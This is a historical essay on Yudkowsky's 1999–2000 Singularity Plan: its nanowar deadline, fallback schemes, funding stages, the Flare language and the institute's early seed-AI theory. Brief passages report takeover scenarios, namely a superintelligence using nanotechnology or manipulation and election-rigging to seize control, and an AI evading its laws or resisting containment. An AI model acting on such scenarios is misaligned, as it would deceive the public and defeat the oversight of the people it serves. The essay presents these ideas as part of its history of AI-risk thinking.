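The example treats every Singularity as equally good. Suppose instead that a Singularity goes well with probability q, and otherwise kills everyone, which is as bad as a nanowar. With d = 1, a Singularity is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If q is 0.4, its value is −0.2, so an action that makes a Singularity more likely does harm unless it also makes a nanowar less likely.

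Yudkowsky could have replied that not building an AI is dangerous too. Suppose the probability of nanowar without an AI is p, and avoiding one is worth 0. Building the AI is then worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth −p, so building is better if q is greater than (1 − p)/2. If a nanowar is certain, any chance of a good AI is enough. Yudkowsky believed something close to this, since he wrote that he didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. But if the chance of a nanowar is 30%, the AI needs a better than 35% chance of going well. The required chance is even higher if people who avoid a nanowar can use the extra time to build a safer AI.

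The case for haste was therefore strongest if nanowar was almost certain, but Yudkowsky's statements about its likelihood were inconsistent. If it was less than certain, he needed an estimate of q, and the method he described had no way to include one.

### What to do if nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky was not confident of winning the race. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005, which he called "damned tenuous". In the table of contents he posted when he announced the Plan, "If nanotech comes first" is the longest section, at 28 kilobytes.

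One of his fallbacks was to build survival stations in space. A station would have to support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a reasonably large society. It would also have to be ready before military nanotechnology and out of the line of fire. He put the survival of the species ahead of any individual's, including his own, because he thought any intelligent life left in the Solar System would eventually build an AI. Engineers could do much of the design work before assemblers existed, and he suggested the institute might start by funding a paper on what a station would require.

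Yudkowsky recommended taking research questions to the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, a nonprofit that discussed nanotechnology and space travel. Space settlement was a familiar idea among nanotechnology enthusiasts, since many of Foresight's first members had come from the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies. But in August 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that weapons would arrive three months before spaceships, which would be too early for the stations. Designing the stations in advance would have had to save those three months.

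Yudkowsky considered a "brute-force" seed AI the most effective fallback. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves per second to Kasparov's two, and guessed that it was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. A brute-force seed AI would likewise make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. Programmers could design it in advance and run it only when nanotechnology had produced fast enough computers.

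In his March 2000 message, Yudkowsky estimated that he needed at least 10^17 operations per second and 10^14 bytes of memory, but that brute force would probably take 10^21 operations per second and 10^16 bytes. He equated the larger figures with a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. He asked his correspondent to delay nanowar for at least a couple of years after the first nanocomputers. He also asked his correspondent to speed up the development of nanocomputers as much as possible, even though they were part of the technology he feared.

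The comparison with chess is not very reassuring, because chess has an exact definition of winning, while a program that rewrites itself has to evaluate whether each change has made it more intelligent. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether people could reach human intelligence by brute force, though he thought human evolution made it worth trying.

If that failed, he suggested attaching tiny devices to a person's neurons to make them intelligent enough to finish the AI. He recognised that devices for use inside the body are much harder to build than weapons for use in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. He also imagined training people with brain scans to notice when they were rationalising, so that a desperate government might trust them with its power. He called this a "fringe probability".

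Yudkowsky's last fallback was for the aftermath of a nuclear war, which he thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might trigger. Brown had told him in January 1999 that such a war would return industry to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades but would not end civilisation. The Plan similarly expects a delay of ten to fifty years, followed by the same race. Yudkowsky proposed storing knowledge about AI and computers where it would survive, perhaps in Australia, together with a time capsule that could last a thousand years. He had reason to want AI to have a head start the second time, since he had told Brown that the industry needed for nanotechnology would probably recover faster than the Internet.

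### Joy's essay and Foresight's guidelines

Fear of nanotechnology reached a much larger audience a few months after the Plan. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so people could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference.

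Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, but Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression ruled that out. Joy also listed intelligent machines among the dangers, while Yudkowsky counted on them as the remedy. Others thought both men were too gloomy about nanotechnology. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

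Foresight preferred safety guidelines. According to Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and others drafted them during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress that June. The participants were still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared. Such guidelines, like the engineering safeguards against grey goo, did little about nanowar.

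The gathering took place in May 2000 under the title "Confronting Singularity", about two months before the institute was founded. Participants in one session discussed whether humanity should keep "all our eggs in one basket" when nanoweapons could damage the Earth. Another session, led by the AI researcher Peter Voss, was about runaway AI. Voss wrote that it was hard to see how people could contain, control or outsmart an AI that could redesign itself and change its own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) also named both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of new risks. People close to the founders were therefore already discussing both dangers, and Yudkowsky himself decided to treat AI mainly as the answer to nanotechnology.

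### What happened to the nanotechnology forecast

The most famous objection to Drexler's assemblers came from Smalley. He argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they were holding. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that machines like them could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler responded that his machines would work without water, by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together in the right position.

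Smalley's argument about fingers is a weak objection to Drexler's design, which doesn't use them. But Smalley was right that living cells don't show that dry, general-purpose assemblers would work, and Drexler could not point to any example that did. Their debate did not settle whether assemblers are possible.

Yudkowsky's argument also depended on when assemblers would arrive. Around the time of Joy's essay, a Nobel laureate on a panel said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil, in *the law of accelerating returns*, accepted that this was right at the current rate of progress. But he claimed that the rate was doubling every decade, so that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. (If the rate doubles smoothly, it takes about 30.)

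Those 25 years are now more or less over, and nobody has built an assembler. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance to a range that ended in 2020, so by his own estimate the chance of having no assembler by then was at most 5%. He could reply that a CRNS date assumes a constant rate of progress, and that the work Drexler wanted never got much support. The US government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of the money went to materials science and very small devices. By 2004, the journalist Ed Regis was describing Drexler in *Wired* as pushed to the margins of the field he had helped to create.

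The results that had impressed Yudkowsky in the Plan were real but a long way from an assembler. Researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, and others had made chemical bonds mechanically. Moving atoms with a laboratory microscope is much easier than building a machine that can copy itself. Chemistry software still falls well short of the precision needed to design the reactions Drexler had in mind. Foresight still offers a $250,000 prize for a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device that can add two eight-bit numbers. The weapons have not appeared either. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the suggested new class of weapons, which would change the world's balance of power, "remains to be realized".

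The deadline behind the Plan was wrong by at least a decade, though none of this proves that assemblers are impossible or that a world with nanoweapons would be stable. With more time, the founders could have been much pickier about the kind of AI they built.

The fear of nanowar outlasted much of the rest of the Plan. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000. The note at the top of the surviving version lists the AI industry, the open-source method, the technological timeline and the instructions for founding an institute, but not the nanotechnology deadline. When he revised the Principles in April 2001, he still named nanowar as the most likely disaster. The theme probably faded gradually between then and about 2005, by which time the institute was presenting AI as the main danger.

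Nanotechnology later reappeared in writing about AI risk as something a superintelligence might invent and use to take over the world. In the forum post *For FAI* (Friendly AI), a reader complained that this scenario made AI researchers less credible. The reader thought a smarter-than-human AI could take control without nanotechnology, by manipulating people and rigging elections.

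## How did the institute come to be founded in July 2000?

Yudkowsky was looking into how to start an institute at least four months before he published the Plan. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), a mailing-list post of 1 September, he asked who had founded the Extropy Institute (the Extropians' own organisation) and the Foresight Institute, how they had incorporated, and where they had found their first funders. He wrote that readers could guess why he wanted to know, but that they shouldn't take it as a promise.

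Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have learned much about what a small charity costs to run. In the Plan, he complained that this was very hard to find out. He said his own figures were guesses that might not even be the right order of magnitude, and he asked readers who knew better to correct them.

### A charity rather than a company

Yudkowsky wanted an institute because he thought people working full-time would get further than volunteers, and because somebody would eventually have to rent supercomputers to run the finished AI. People who wanted to give money also needed an obvious place to send it. If the institute was a public charity, American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Private foundations could also give it grants, since by convention they fund public charities and rarely each other.

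He considered raising venture capital and rejected it, mainly because it would take too long. He put a start-up's chance of failure at 90%. Even a successful one would have to build and sell products for years before its founders could turn to the "real" project, and by then "the planet will probably have fried". He thought investors would probably also insist on keeping the AI's design secret, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers instead of one and a thousand volunteers. He also did not expect an investor to accept the project's purpose, which was "to bring about the end of the human condition", with any profit as a pleasant side effect.

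The comparison of ten developers with a thousand volunteers assumes that the volunteers would turn up, which he couldn't yet test because he had no project. The argument about time is better, but it depends on the nanotechnology deadline. With twenty or thirty years to spare, it would have been reasonable to start a company that first made money and then built the AI.

Yudkowsky didn't mind Singularitarians getting rich along the way. He imagined a company that would sell CDs and technical support for the institute's free software, and called it "Crimson Headgear Inc.", a play on the name of the Linux company Red Hat.

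### What it would cost

The Plan divides the institute's growth into four stages. Yudkowsky gave no dates for them because he expected the institute to advance whenever it received money, which he thought usually depended on luck. He thought it should skip the early stages if, for example, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, offered it ten million dollars.

| Stage | Funding | What the money would pay for |
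|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000–12,000 | The legal work to get a board and charity status, so that the institute could accept gifts and apply for grants |
| Short-term | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time programmers |
| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist, conventions and central offices |
| Long-term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI itself, cognitive science research, advance design of space survival stations, and mass publicity |

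As a rough check on the short-term figures, he noted that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999.

Yudkowsky wanted about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available in all so that the project could survive for at least three years. This would pay for two programmers. One would write Flare, a new programming language, and Yudkowsky would write Aicore, the core architecture of the AI. He could also launch the project with about $30,000 and hope that grants followed. If there was no money, he knew of three people who might volunteer part-time, but he warned that without funding he would soon have very little time for the work himself.

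The proposal was therefore partly a request for his own salary, and he said so openly. He argued that trying to create a Singularity was as real a job as running a factory, and that asking people to make sacrifices for it would use up their willpower instead of money.

Yudkowsky was asking for an opening budget of $300,000, far less than he thought the goal required. He thought $10 million might be enough to develop the software as far as necessary, but only "given indefinite time". He expected to have a chance of beating the nanowar deadline only in the long-term stage, which started at more than 300 times the opening budget. The first money was supposed to make the institute credible enough to attract the rest.

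If foundations refused to pay for general AI, he could offer them a project they might like better, an AI that would teach children mathematics from arithmetic to calculus. He wanted to build one eventually, but considered doing it first a last resort because it would take time and talent from the main project.

### The search for a founder

Yudkowsky had designed the institute but wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as its founder, even at the beginning. The founder would file tax returns, telephone foundations, talk to donors and journalists, and manage projects. He thought this took a well-known type of personality that he didn't have, and he saw his own job as writing Aicore. He invited anyone with enough drive, charisma and dedication to the Singularity to "give me a ring", and promised to consider imperfect candidates.

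Finding suitable board members was also difficult. Yudkowsky believed that the law generally kept a charity's employees from making up its board, although California let them hold up to 49% of the seats. He could think of only two Singularitarians he wanted as directors, including himself, and the institute would probably employ both. So the ideal recruit was a committed Singularitarian who didn't need a salary and, preferably, could pay someone else's.

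The surviving text of the Plan is a later revision, but this design for the institute was probably in the original. When Yudkowsky announced the Plan on the Extropians list, he promised an estimate of the cost of getting started, and the table of contents already included sections on funding, leadership, the board and "Institute initiation".

### The Foresight gathering in May

On 18 May 2000, Yudkowsky released version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his explanation of how to build a seed AI. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he told the mailing list, though he said he had published only the beginning. He hoped to print a copy in time for the Foresight Institute's gathering, "Confronting Singularity", which opened in Palo Alto the next day.

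The gathering was a good place to look for the supporters he wanted. He already hoped to reach readers through Slashdot, and the Plan named Eric Raymond, the best-known writer on open-source software, as a celebrity worth converting. The Foresight Institute listed Raymond, Jeff Bates of Slashdot and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as tentative session leaders. The list shows only what the organisers planned, so the three may not all have attended.

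Some sessions were close to the institute's later concerns. A series of workshops was to consider whether to embrace new technologies or to give some of them up, as Joy had proposed in *Wired* that spring. In his session on runaway AI, Voss wanted participants to imagine being the AI and ask what morality it would develop, and whether motives embedded deeply in its design would keep directing its goals.

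Josh Hall, who led a session on "Machine Rights", thought it would be "blatantly stupid" to create superhuman sociopaths. He did not trust the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put human welfare ahead of the robot's own. He expected a very intelligent machine to find ways around its laws, just as the clever people companies hire find ways around tax law. He asked whether programmers could instead make a machine want to do the right thing. Yudkowsky had a similar opinion of Asimov's laws and feared, among other things, that a nervous board would demand them.

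### The agreement with the Atkinses

The fullest early account of the founding is the institute's Wikipedia article from November 2005, which survives as a copy in a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005). According to the article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for several years, and founded the institute after long discussions of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence.

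The word "risk" may partly reflect when the article was written, since the institute's view of AI had changed by 2005. That change is less likely to have affected the account of how the two men met.

The Wikipedia article names only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. Timelines adds Sabine Atkins, as does the history the Singularity Institute published in 2011, which calls both Atkinses internet entrepreneurs. Three founders is the better answer, because the institute was in a position to know and the Wikipedia article gives no reason to think Sabine Atkins wasn't involved.

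The sources also disagree about the day. The Wikipedia article gives 22 July 2000, and Timelines gives 27 July. Neither quotes the articles of incorporation, which would settle the question. The later date seems more likely because it was a Thursday, while 22 July was a Saturday, when a state office would not normally register a corporation. Dates elsewhere in the Wikipedia article are also imprecise. It places the release of two popular books on AI, by Moravec and Kurzweil, "right around the founding" in 2000, although both were on sale by 1999. The founders may have signed something on the Saturday and registered the institute on the Thursday, but this is a guess.

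They incorporated in Atlanta, Georgia, although Yudkowsky had studied California's rules for boards. By September 2000, Atkins was signing his e-mails as the institute's "Director" and Yudkowsky as "Research Fellow". Atkins's title may mean only that he sat on the board, but even then he was more than a donor. This was close to the division of labour Yudkowsky had asked for, in which he had a research post and somebody else represented the organisation. He still answered questions about its purpose, replying "We're here to build the superintelligence" when someone on the list questioned whether its members were just exercising a belief system.

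It is less clear how much the Atkinses gave. The institute did not begin accepting donations until April 2001, so they probably paid for nearly everything before then. The smallest plausible amount would cover the legal fees, which Yudkowsky had estimated at $1,000 to $15,000, with $10,000 as his best guess. If they also paid him to work full-time, the total was several times higher, but there is no sign that they put up the whole $300,000 at the start. The best evidence would be the institute's first tax return, for 2000, which is listed on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page.

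With the Atkinses' support, the institute had donors from the day it was founded. Yudkowsky had expected that a new institute might have to get its charity status before looking for a donor.

### What the founders dropped from the Plan

In January 2000, Yudkowsky had believed that a mind was too complex for any single project to build on a realistic budget. He proposed making Aicore open-source, so that anyone could read, use and improve the code. He argued that every brilliant idea attracts more programmers to an open project but uses up programmers' time in a closed one.

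He also wanted businesses to have a reason to join in. They would first use the AI to help programmers write and debug software. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, by his figure, so even a modest tool could save companies a great deal. An industry would grow up around the free code, as one had around Linux, and its companies would do much of the further development at their own expense.

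The founders gave up this strategy almost at once. Yudkowsky marked much of the Plan obsolete five weeks after the incorporation. Timelines quotes his explanation that the institute now existed and that *Coding a Transhuman AI 2* had caused "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". In the note at the top of the surviving version, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. A private research team would now design it in three stages. The institute had no current plans for open-source development, and an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

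He seems to have begun changing his mind before the institute existed, since the first version of the new theory came out in May. The founders may therefore have already had a small, closed project in mind when they incorporated.

The explanation is rather thin for such a large change. In January, Yudkowsky had thought that building a mind would need the help of a whole industry, and by September he thought a private team might be enough. His reason was a document he had written himself, whose first release he had called only a beginning. He cited no program that had worked better than expected. The new estimate was also convenient, because a couple of donors could pay for a few researchers but could not create an industry.

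Making the code private also undid parts of the Plan that had depended on openness. One objection to venture capital had been that investors would insist on a private design, but the institute had now chosen one itself. The arguments about speed and purpose still favoured a charity, but the thousand volunteers no longer counted in its favour. The engineers' freedom to leave if the board meddled had also depended on open code, which the institute could not withhold from them. With private code, they would need a legal right to take their work with them as well as a contract that let them resign freely.

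The institute still launched the Flare language as an open-source project in July 2001, but by then Flare was intended as a tool for building the AI and no longer as the start of an industry.

### Tax-exempt status

The institute had a website by mid-September 2000. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April 2001 that it had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the status he had specified in the Plan. It was now accepting tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal.

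Yudkowsky also sent news of the tax exemption to Foresight, which published it as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He told potential donors that the institute was, for the time being, analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and had begun to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. The institute's tax returns described this purpose in similar terms. He ended by reminding readers to come to the Singularity session at that weekend's Foresight gathering.

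## How did the institute intend to build a seed AI?

In its first year as a charity, the institute told donors that it would eventually build the seed AI itself. By then, Yudkowsky had worked out two ways to build one. In the first, a whole software industry, whose members might not care about the Singularity, would do most of the work over about a decade. In the second, a small private team would build it alone.

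### A plan worked out backwards

Yudkowsky started by designing the final system. In September 1998, he posted a half-finished version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long document on the design of a mind that could improve itself. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a superintelligence. When a mailing-list subscriber asked him in June 1999 whether he had started building "this beast", he replied that designing was fine, but he first had to make sure there would be an internet able to run it and enough programmers able to write it.

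He already had an idea of how to get them. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky had written in his notes that he might be able to map out "the full Path to the Singularity". He had noticed that a programming language he was designing, Flare, could lead to a program that improved its own code, and that such a program could lead to a seed AI. The Plan sets out this path in fourteen stages, and these are the main ones:

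| Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero and Flare One | A language whose programs are easy for other programs to read and change |
| Aicore One | A framework for reasoning about any subject that a programmer describes to it |
| Flare Two | AI inside the language itself, so that programmers can leave details to it |
| Aicore Two | A rewritten framework, with a worldwide pool in which AIs share what they have learned |
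| Self-optimizing compiler | AI that can translate any program, including itself, into faster code |
| Aicore Three | Modules that learn to work together without a programmer connecting them |
| Elisson | The seed AI |

The design centred on Aicore. Programmers would add a module for each subject, which Yudkowsky called a "domdule" (for "domain module"), and each module needed four abilities. In one of his examples, a module for a company's cash flow would have to represent payments and balances as data; notice simple facts about them, such as that one customer pays later every month; understand why this matters, perhaps because the company will soon be unable to pay wages; and invent a remedy, such as a new payment schedule. The framework would supply general skills like planning and prediction, so that an AI that had learned to spot anomalies in one subject could, with some practice, spot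 them in another. In Aicore One, however, programmers would still have to write by hand whatever a module noticed, and the system could not learn a new subject by itself.

Earlier AI companies had attracted investors by promising to replace human experts. Yudkowsky considered that promise hazardous and preferred a duller product, a programming aid. He thought building one would bring the seed AI closer, because a program that understands other programs is partway to understanding itself. The aid might also save large software projects that were getting too complicated to finish.

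Yudkowsky expected that these tools would start to be used to improve themselves with the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he took from another Singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen. By then, he expected programmers to have taught the AI enough about code for it to translate any program into Flare, and Flare into machine code that ran as fast as anything written by hand. The AI could then read and optimise every part of its own program.

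Even so, Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough. He expected both the compiler and Aicore Three to be superbly optimised and full of coding tricks, but to lack a "fundamental spark of creativity" and be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. He wrote of Elisson, "We will add the spark of creativity", but did not explain how. Most of the plan was therefore for collecting tools, computers and programmers for a final step that nobody knew how to take. He believed the principles in *Coding a Transhuman AI* would be sufficient for that step, although he expected to look back on them in five years and laugh.

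If Elisson showed enough promise, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, which might cost two million dollars. Yudkowsky also wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that a superintelligence could use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, and then release machines that would disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. He admitted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be completely wrong.

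### Why Eurisko was the model

Yudkowsky thought the early stages were feasible because Lenat's Eurisko, a program from around 1980, had already done something similar. Eurisko could change its heuristics, or rules of thumb, as well as apply them. Such a program might change the rule "Investigate extreme cases" to "Investigate cases close to extremes". If the new rule led to better results, the program would use it more often, including to search for further rules.

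Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a war game about fleets of spaceships. Lenat won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet the program had helped him design, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Eurisko also came up with new designs for microchip components. Yudkowsky wanted Aicore One to be an open-source program with the same range, and believed that a thousand programmers would have been playing with Eurisko if its code had been available.

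Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's method as much as its results. He wrote in the Plan that other AI researchers had captured single aspects of thought, and that Eurisko was the only real attempt at a whole mind. He found the field's history encouraging because that one attempt had gone fairly well. From Lenat's papers, he concluded that the main talent required was the willingness to "grit your teeth" and write every feature the program needed, however much work it was.

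Eurisko is limited evidence because it was a single attempt, and it was less independent than a seed AI would have to be. Lenat steered it between runs and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first *Traveller* victory. The program also did not keep improving until it surpassed him. In Yudkowsky's later chain-reaction analogy, its discoveries did not lead to enough further discoveries to keep the process going.

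Yudkowsky (2002) was somewhat more careful about Eurisko, acknowledging in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that its results were controversial and might have been "mildly exaggerated". He was still surprised that hardly anyone had reused its self-modifying heuristics, and noted that even Lenat had apparently not carried them over to his next project, Cyc. He guessed that the hidden code and complicated design had put people off. Lenat, who knew the program best, may instead have decided that its approach could go no further.

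### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky gave up on the industry in 2000, after rewriting *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he wrote that the new version discussed both how to build a general intelligence and the special problems of an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Three stages for a private team replaced the fourteen stages, but the note in the Plan announcing this change does not describe the new stages.

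He explained what was wrong with open source in July 2001, when a mailing-list subscriber called Reason asked why the institute had no public project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers worked on software together. Reason thought that ten or twenty part-time programmers might at least get some code written. Yudkowsky answered that the institute might open-source some of its tools, but that the AI itself was unsuitable for three reasons:

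- Open-source projects do best when programmers already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers rarely join until there is a running program that does something impressive, and an AI might need "a heckuva lot of coding" before it could do anything at all.
- Volunteers work separately and only roughly in step, whereas an AI would need a very close team, especially at the start.

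He said he had learned this from reading Eric Raymond, but the Plan had already quoted Raymond at length in favour of open source. The Plan also mentions the second problem, that volunteers need something they can run and see working, and suggests paying full-time programmers to get that far. So the main change was in his view of the task. In the Plan, he had compared Aicore to the basic protocols of the Web, which a small group can write and thousands of others can build on. By 2001, he thought of the AI as a single design whose parts a few people had to work out together.

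This change was reasonable if he was right about the design, and the first two reasons for it are good either way. But it deprived him of the outside help the Plan had relied on, including the brilliant ideas he had expected strangers to contribute.

In the summer of 2001, Yudkowsky's public case for secrecy was that openness would not work. None of his three reasons was about danger, even though Reason had asked directly whether open-sourcing the work could be "a bad thing" or damage the mission. Yudkowsky, who had published *Creating Friendly AI* a month earlier, could have replied that somebody might use the code to build an unfriendly AI. His e-mail was short, and he may have left out other reasons.

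### The Flare project

The institute did open one tool to volunteers, the programming language Flare. It launched the project on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, and KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch the next day. Myshkin answered only to the institute's board, so Yudkowsky, who wrote the specifications, had no authority over him. The project's website, Flare, listed Mike Li, Michael Baj and Richard Walker as the other members.

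The main idea of Flare was that a program should be able to carry notes about itself. In LISP, a language AI researchers had long favoured, both programs and data are lists, so one program can easily read and edit another. But the meaning of an item in a list often depends on its position, so inserting a new item can change the meaning of those after it. Flare would instead store programs in XML, which gives every piece of data a named label. A program could then attach a note to a line of code without disturbing anything else.

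The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how an AI could improve code by using notes attached to it. Suppose a function sorts a list of names. A programmer attaches one note saying the function must alter only the list, and another with a set of tests. The AI reads the notes, changes the function, and runs it. If the new version alters anything else, the language reports an error and the AI discards the change. If the new version passes the tests and runs faster, the AI keeps it.

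This would have been convenient for beginners in self-improvement, but it would not have helped with the hard part, thinking of good changes. The institute acknowledged this limit in the same document, estimating that nine-tenths, "maybe ninety-seven hundredths", of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages. Flare would only save the researchers from having to become compiler experts first.

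At the launch, the project had a design but no code. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped the team would write its first line in late August. The institute thought Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, in which case the researchers would have to imitate it in Python, an existing language. The website offered design documents but no finished interpreter, the program needed to run Flare code.

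The sources disagree about when the project ended. The 2005 Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* says that the institute "quietly shelved" it within a year, which would be by July 2002, while Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. Both may be right, since the team could have stopped working well before anybody announced the cancellation. According to the Wikipedia article, the institute shelved the project because it had decided that inventing a language for AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem".

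Flare's failure is telling because Yudkowsky had called it the easiest and most conventional project in the Plan, one that any competent and creative programmer could take over from him. He had wanted to begin with it partly to give the institute an early success to show people. It was also well suited to open source by his later standards, except that there was no running program to attract volunteers.

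### The theory of 2001 and 2002

The institute made more progress on theory. On 18 May 2001 it released *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a document about the length of a short book, meant as the starting point for a theory. Yudkowsky released its successor, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, in April 2002 as a draft chapter for a book Goertzel was co-editing. The Wikipedia article on Yudkowsky describes *Levels* as a more thorough version of the same theory, and in 2005 still called it the most detailed account the institute had made public.

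*Levels* mainly argues that no single principle explains intelligence. Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to the organs of a body. A person cannot live without a heart, and he thought that a mind likewise consists of specialised parts that cannot work without one another. He arranged these parts in five levels, each built on the one before: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", meaning that they chose one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. In his view, a successful project would start with a crude version of every necessary part, together forming a "complete but imbecilic mind". The programmers could then use whatever intelligence it had to help them build the rest.

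That last step is how the theory leads to a seed AI. Evolution built many complex abilities in animals long before any animal had general intelligence, so general intelligence could not help design those abilities. An AI project could start with a very low level of general intelligence, and every part built later could benefit from it.

Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly the failure of simpler approaches, which he recognized was weak by itself. Researchers had failed to build minds without senses, but he pointed out that they had also failed to build minds without two legs. To show that the lack of senses explained these failures, he needed to explain specifically how senses contribute to thinking. He did, but the obvious way to test his explanation was to build part of the system, and the institute had not done so.

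The theory was also in tension with the plan it was supposed to support. In 2000, Yudkowsky had decided that a small team might be enough to build a mind, but two years later he wrote that the problem of AI is "always harder and deeper than it looks". A better theory can reduce the work by showing which parts are unnecessary, but *Levels* is largely a warning against leaving parts out.

### The search for programmers

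After Flare, the institute focused on finding a few exceptional people. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

Yudkowsky set out his requirements for programmers in "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", a page that the blogger jefftk (2017) quotes in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* and dates to 2003. (The Wikipedia article mentions a similar job description, "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer", which the institute released in June 2004 and was probably a version of the same page.) Any "decent True Hacker" could do the tasks that were separable from the deep problems of AI, but there might be few such positions, and Yudkowsky expected fierce competition for them. For these he asked for programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output",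 and recommended learning the basics of cognitive science. He reserved the rest of the work for geniuses. The team would probably write in Java, an ordinary commercial language.

Academic training counted for little. Yudkowsky was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", though he promised not to hold one against anyone permanently. He also admitted writing much of the page to scare people away, and thought the right applicants would have needed only a hint.

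Scaring people away was a strange way to recruit for an organisation that few programmers had heard of, though it makes some sense if one bad colleague can ruin a small project. The page probably discouraged modest, competent people more than overconfident ones, and it harmed Yudkowsky's reputation for years. A machine-learning researcher told jefftk that a crank had clearly written it. When jefftk asked about it in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that the field has moved past, rather than one that its author wants to retract.

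In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that every true hacker wants to code an AI and save the world, and he wanted as many of them as possible, but by 2003 he wanted only a few. Michael Wilson, who became the institute's second researcher in 2004, went further. In a message from a mailing list for people who hoped to become seed AI programmers, quoted by Corwin (2005) in *Fwd*, Wilson expected the theory to come from one person and doubted that a large team would help much in writing the program.

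### Why the institute did not build one

By the end of 2005, the institute had published several long documents about seed AI and designed part of a programming language. It had not released any version of Aicore or begun a "full-scale implementation effort", for which it was still choosing between C++ and Java. In 2008 it helped found OpenCog, an open-source AI project, but that was based on Goertzel's designs and his company's software.

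Lack of money is one possible explanation, but the first steps were supposed to be cheap. Yudkowsky had guessed in the Plan that the institute would need about $100,000 to get started, and in the spring of 2004 it was still looking for donors who would match $10,000 in gifts to support him, according to the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004). With so little money, it could not have hired a team of first-rate programmers. Yudkowsky had planned to start by working out the design in more detail and then writing a skeleton AI called SimpleMind, probably in a month or two, using Python if Flare wasn't ready. This did not happen, although one person with a salary and a computer could have done it.

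In 2004 the institute adopted a policy of not starting to build an AI until it had shown that the result would be safe. Concern for safety may also explain why it wrote no AI in the following years, but it cannot explain the years before, when Yudkowsky was saying that he wanted the Singularity as soon as possible.

The most likely reason is that he did not know what to build. He published new accounts of how to make a seed AI in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2002, but none seems to have been precise enough for a programmer to start work from. The stated reason for ending Flare also concerned theory rather than money or danger. The lack of money and the question of safety would have mattered more if the theory had been ready.

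### How others built capable AI

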